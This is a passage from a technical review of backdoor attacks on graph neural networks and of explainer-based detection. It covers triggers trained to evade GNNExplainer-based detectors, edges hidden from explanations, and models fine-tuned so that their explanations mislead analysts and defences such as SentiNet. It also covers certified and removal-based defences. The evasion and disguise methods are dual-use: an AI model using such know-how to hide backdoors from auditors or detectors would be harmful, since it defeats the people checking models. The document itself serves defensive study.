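| Trained against GNNExplainer | 0.723 | 0.392 | 0.569 | 0.62 |

The composite detector had a lower F1 against the trained triggers than against random ones, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. The decline was about the same when all six datasets had equal weight. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the gap was smaller, with an F1 of 0.74 for trained triggers and 0.76 for random ones.

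XGBD's F1 fell much more, from 0.631 to 0.195 on PROTEINS. XGBD flags a graph only if the part of the graph selected by the explanation is enough for a near-certain prediction, so it fails when the explanation leaves out too much of the trigger. But XGBD also did badly against TRAP, so part of the decline may come from the irregular shape of optimised triggers. On DBLP, XGBD's F1 instead rose from 0.347 to 0.689. It had risen almost as much for low-importance placement, so the result for random triggers may be the unusual one.

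With equal weights, the explainability score's F1 falls slightly against trained triggers, from 0.583 to 0.569, although it appears to improve when the weights are unequal. It had little room to fall, because it was already below the F1 of flagging every graph.

### Why the loss curve still gave the triggers away

When exactly two measurements were positive, the elbow and the curvature of GNNExplainer's loss curve each made up 22.1% of the positives for trained triggers, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. For random triggers, the elbow made up 20.7% and the curvature 18.6%. Downer and colleagues explain that even a trained trigger must be strong enough to work, and that this strength remains detectable.

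The generator's objective suggests a further reason, because it penalises the values in the mask but does not account for how the explainer reached them. GNNExplainer searches for edges that produce the target label. If it leaves out the trigger, it has to produce that label from clean edges that mostly support a different label, so its loss should fall slowly or level off at a high value. A mask that gives the target label a probability of 0.30 has a loss of 1.20, compared with 0.03 for a probability of 0.97. If the explainer does find the trigger, the loss should fall unusually fast. The composite detector can flag either case.

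The test is weaker than the term "adaptive attack" suggests. Downer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole detector, but the generator trains against only the edge mask. Its objective does not penalise an unusual loss curve, high prediction confidence or a change in the graph's degree variance. The generator was also trained against a somewhat different explainer from the one it had to evade, because the simulated explainer minimises only the prediction loss, whereas the detector's GNNExplainer also penalises the size and entropy of the mask.

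The same team designed the defence and ran the attack, testing 93 trained attacks against 544 random ones. Two attacks that do not target this detector were harder for it to detect, with accuracy of 73% against TRAP and 70% against Motif-Backdoor when two positives were required. An attack aimed at all seven measurements would probably do better than the one the team built, so an F1 of 0.723 is an optimistic estimate of the detector's performance against a well-informed attacker.

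### Hiding edges from an explainer without a backdoor

Attackers can also mislead explainers when the model is clean. In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who knows a trained node classifier's parameters but cannot change them. At test time, the attacker adds edges between a chosen node and others, at most as many as the node already has. The attacker tries to make the classifier give the node a chosen wrong label while keeping the added edges out of the explanation. Downer and colleagues' generator penalises essentially the same quantity, the mask values of added edges.

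The table below gives the results for the citation network Cora. The third column is the share of added edges that GNNExplainer ranked among its top 15. The last column is NDCG, a ranking score that is higher when the added edges rank nearer the top.

| Attack | Reached the chosen label | Added edges in the top 15 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 100% | 73% | 0.434 |
| Gradient attack that avoids the original explanation | 99.8% | 72% | 0.435 |
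| Attack on the model and explainer together | 100% | 65% | 0.356 |
| Random edges to nodes of the target class | 63% | 55% | 0.342 |

In the second attack, the attacker explains the original prediction and avoids linking the target to nodes in that explanation. This did nothing to hide the new edges, which is further evidence against using an explanation made before the attack to choose a position.

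The joint attack only partly hid its edges. They changed the prediction every time, yet by NDCG they ranked almost as low as random edges. Nearly two thirds of them were still in the top 15, so an investigator who checked all 15 would find most of them. One who had time to check only the first few would do much worse than against an ordinary attack.

Fan and colleagues write that the two goals, making the attack succeed and hiding the edges, "essentially contradict each other". They combined the goals in one loss, with a weight on hiding. At a weight of 20 the attack still always succeeded on Cora, but at 50 its success rate fell to 95%, and higher weights did not hide the edges any better. The goals do conflict, but the attacker could hide the edges to a useful degree before the attack's success rate fell.

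The attack also worked against PGExplainer. On the citation network CiteSeer, the share of added edges in the top 15 fell from 40% with the gradient attack to 29% with the joint attack, while the success rate stayed at 99%.

The approach also works for backdoors, as Downer and colleagues' attack demonstrates, but under harder conditions. Fan and colleagues optimise the edges separately for each target, using the exact model to be explained. Someone who poisons training data cannot see the victim's finished model and has to rely on a surrogate, although an attacker who supplies the finished model does not. A backdoor trigger also has to be regular enough for the model to learn it.

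### Moving the explanation while the prediction stays the same

*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who wants to change the explanation of a clean model's prediction while keeping the prediction correct. The attacker knows the explainer's loss function and original output, but not its internal parameters. They may add or delete only a few edges, must keep every edge of the original explanation in the graph, and must leave the distribution of node degrees almost unchanged.

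On MUTAG, an attack that changed two edges replaced 65% of the edges in GNNExplainer's explanation and 70% of those in the explanation from GSAT, another explainer. Changing two edges at random replaced 35% of GNNExplainer's edges, so around half of the effect did not require choosing the edges carefully. Some of that instability comes from GNNExplainer's random starting values. An attacker who did not know the explainer's loss function and guessed a substitute still replaced 43% of the edges.

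Such changes are also hard to notice. Li and colleagues compared the altered graphs with the originals using two measures of structural similarity, and every pair scored above 0.95.

Keeping the choice of explainer secret may not protect a defender, because changes that mislead one explainer can also mislead others. When Li and colleagues gave their altered MUTAG graphs to four other types of explainer, 35% to 54% of the explanatory edges changed. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) reports a similar result, in which changes optimised against PGExplainer also misled GNNExplainer, Grad-CAM and SubgraphX.

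Switching explainers also weakens detection. Downer and colleagues ran their detector on random triggers with PGExplainer and with CaptumExplainer, each of which supports only five of the seven measurements. When two positives were required, F1 averaged 0.70 and 0.69 over the six datasets, compared with 0.79 for GNNExplainer. On these figures, replacing GNNExplainer would weaken the detector more than the trained triggers did.

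Li and colleagues did not test backdoored models, and their numbers may overstate the danger to a backdoor detector. In a clean molecule, several groups of bonds support the same prediction, so a small change can make the explainer switch from one group to another. In a triggered molecule, often only one group strongly supports the target label and the remaining bonds support a different label, so the explainer has no equally good alternative unless the attacker provides one.

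### Backdoors that also change the explanation

The attacks above alter the graph. An attacker who trains the model can instead build the deception into its parameters. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, did this by fine-tuning a well-trained image classifier on ordinary images and images with a small square patch as the trigger. For triggered images, the training loss rewarded both the target label and explanations that resembled a chosen one.

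In their "full disguise" attack, the chosen explanation is the one the original model gave for the same image. A triggered picture of a dog gets the label "automobile", while the explanation still highlights the dog's head. The attack succeeded almost every time with each of three explainers, and accuracy on clean images stayed within about one percentage point of the original 91.9%.

They then tested SentiNet, which pastes an image's most influential region onto clean images. With an ordinary backdoor, a classifier using SentiNet's measurements separated triggered from clean images with at least 97% accuracy. With the disguised backdoor, accuracy was at most 66.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The explanation hardly overlapped with the trigger, so SentiNet cut out the wrong region. The attack also bypassed Februus, another defense that relies on finding the most influential region.

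Another experiment suggests that the method does not depend on images. Noppel and colleagues attacked a classifier that detects malicious Android apps, using ten rare web addresses as the trigger. The model classified all triggered malware as harmless. The explanation's top ten features had a 99.9% overlap with the harmless features they had chosen. An analyst who checked the explanation would have found apparent support for the wrong answer.

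The threat model applies when a backdoor enters a graph model through a malicious training service or a downloaded model. It does not apply when defenders filter training data, because they train the model themselves. Jiang and Li's detector, which screens inputs with integrated gradients, therefore looks the most exposed. Noppel and colleagues defeated explainers closely related to integrated gradients. They attacked plain gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that passes relevance scores back through the network.

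Using several explainers may work better against models trained to mislead explainers than against altered graphs. A model fine-tuned to deceive one explainer generally did not deceive the others, although there was some transfer between Grad-CAM and the relevance method. Noppel and colleagues suggest checking whether several explainers agree, but note that an attacker could include several in the training loss. They left that attack to future work.

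Fidelity and infidelity might also reveal a disguised backdoor, because they check an explanation against the model's predictions. For example, the backdoored model might predict "not mutagenic" with a probability of 0.98 for a triggered molecule, while the disguised explanation highlights the bonds that made the original model predict "mutagenic".

- Without those bonds, the trigger remains and has less to overcome. The probability rises to 0.99, so fidelity is −0.01.
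- With only those bonds, the trigger is gone. The probability falls to 0.05, so infidelity is 0.93.

The molecule's explainability score is −0.94. Jiang and Li's detector flags only high scores, so it would miss this molecule. A detector that also flagged unusually low scores might catch it, if clean molecules rarely score that low. This is uncertain because a model can also give strange predictions for small fragments of clean molecules.

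### What a certified explanation guarantees

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) also developed a defence, XGNNCert, which they present in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*. It provably limits how far an attacker can move an explanation by changing a given number of edges. They wanted a proof because, they argue, stronger attacks often break defences supported only by experiments.

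1. A fixed rule assigns every pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups, 70 by default, whether or not an edge links the pair.
2. XGNNCert builds 70 subgraphs. Each contains the graph's real edges from one group. It also contains every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not those edges exist in the graph.
3. The model classifies each subgraph, and the label with the most votes wins.
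4. An explainer scores the edges of each subgraph that received the winning label. An edge gets a vote whenever its score is in the top 30%, and the real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

The artificial edges in step 2 are the same whatever the attacker does, so changing one real edge can affect only one subgraph. After $M$ changes, each vote count has moved by at most $M$, and the gap between two counts by at most $2M$. Ignoring ties, the result is safe if

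$$n_y - n_b > 2M \quad\text{and}\quad n_l - n_h > 2M$$

Here $n_y$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the winning label and the runner-up. The second condition guarantees that at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ explanatory edges remain in the explanation. In that condition, $n_l$ is the vote count of the explanatory edge ranked $\lambda$, and $n_h$ is that of the competing edge ranked $k-\lambda+1$, counting edges the attacker might add as competitors.

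For example, suppose the label wins by 48 votes to 22. The first condition then allows 12 changes. To keep two of the five explanatory edges, the second of them must stay ahead of the fourth competitor. If those two have 40 and 27 votes respectively, the second condition allows six changes. The certificate therefore covers six changes, the smaller of the two limits.

On SG+House, a synthetic dataset in which a house-shaped pattern is the correct explanation, XGNNCert guaranteed that two of the five correct edges would stay in the explanation despite 6.2 arbitrary changes on average. It did much better than guaranteed against an earlier attack by the same group. On Benzene, a dataset of real molecules, an attack that changed two edges altered only 1.4% of the explanatory edges, compared with 84% for an earlier defence that had no proof.

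The protection makes explanations less accurate on some data. With PGExplainer, the share of explanatory edges that were correct fell from 0.74 to 0.73 on SG+House and from 0.53 to 0.37 on FC, another molecular dataset. The protection also requires 70 explanations per graph. Running them one after another would take about a minute for a molecule at the speed Guan and colleagues measured for PGExplainer. Li and colleagues did not use GNNExplainer because its results vary too much between runs, so the composite detector, which depends on GNNExplainer's loss curve, could not simply adopt the certificate.

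The guarantee protects explanations against edge changes at test time. Li and colleagues assume that the voting classifier labels the original graph correctly, but the vote counting does not depend on this assumption, so the bound should hold even if the model contains a backdoor. If a clean molecule has a certificate for six changes and the trigger changes five edges, the label cannot flip and the attack fails. A successful attack must change more edges than the certificate covers, so a clean graph's certificate never applies to the explanation of the attacked graph, which is what a backdoor detector has to examine.

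A certificate could still help in one situation, when the explainer already finds the trigger. The certificate for that triggered graph limits how far a few extra edges can push the trigger out of the explanation. This would block attacks of the kind Li and colleagues described in 2024. It would not help against triggers that avoid the explanation from the start, models trained to give false explanations, or triggers that add nodes or change features.

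### When removing a cause changes almost nothing

However the model is trained, a trigger must influence the prediction to work. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, which presents the node-level defence PRAETORIAN, treats this as a necessary condition for any effective backdoor. If a trigger consists of added edges and changes the label of a clean graph, deleting all of those edges restores the old label. Every successful attack of this kind therefore leaves at least one set of edges with high fidelity in the graph.

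On a small graph, a defender could look for that set without an explainer by testing every small set of edges. A molecule with 20 bonds has 21,699 sets of one to five bonds, fewer than the 28,000 model runs that a single SubgraphX search path can take. Such a search would find any five-edge trigger. But a protein graph with 73 edges has 15 million sets of exactly five edges, and a defender who does not know the trigger's size would have to test larger sets too.

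Clean graphs can also contain small sets of edges whose removal changes the predicted label. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding such edges in ordinary graphs. A more thorough search will find these sets in more clean graphs, so it does not by itself separate triggered graphs from clean ones.

Bajaj and colleagues also point out that most explainers choose a subgraph that correlates strongly with the prediction, and that removing it does not necessarily change the prediction. The prediction stays the same when the graph contains another sufficient reason for it. For example, if a molecule contains two copies of a trigger and either is enough to activate the backdoor, removing one copy leaves the backdoor active.

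| Trigger copies in the molecule | Probability of the target label |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 |
| One | 0.97 |
| None | 0.12 |

GNNExplainer may return only one of the two copies of the trigger, since one is sufficient for the prediction. Removing that copy lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97, a fidelity of 0.01, whereas removing both would lower it to 0.86. If the returned copy alone produces a probability of 0.95, infidelity is 0.03 and the explainability score is −0.02, which a clean molecule could easily have. The explainer has found a real cause of the prediction, but the removal test understates its importance because the other copy remains.

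Other tests are less vulnerable. One copy alone still produces the target label with 0.95 confidence, so a sufficiency test like XGBD's can work, although it would need a lower threshold than XGBD's own 0.99999. SubgraphX should also rank both copies highly, because its Shapley values average what each copy adds with and without the other. Each copy adds 0.85 when the other is absent and 0.01 when it is present, so each gets a value of 0.43. A counterfactual search like DMGNN's can also find both copies.

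Spare copies also require the attacker to make more changes to the graph, and Downer and colleagues found larger triggers easier to detect. In node classification, PRAETORIAN's internal score is designed to detect repeated trigger patterns. But overdetermination can occur without extra edges. In a clean-label attack, the ordinary content of a poisoned training graph acts as the second sufficient cause, so removing the trigger may hardly change the prediction.

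A defender could respond by explaining the graph again after each removal. In the two-copy example, the second round would find the remaining copy, and deleting it would lower the probability to 0.12. Two rounds of GNNExplainer would take about 12 seconds. Clean molecules also lose their labels if the defender deletes enough edges, so the defender would need to compare the number of deletions with the number needed for clean validation graphs. A trigger with many spare copies could need as many deletions as a clean molecule, but it would then have to cover much of the graph.
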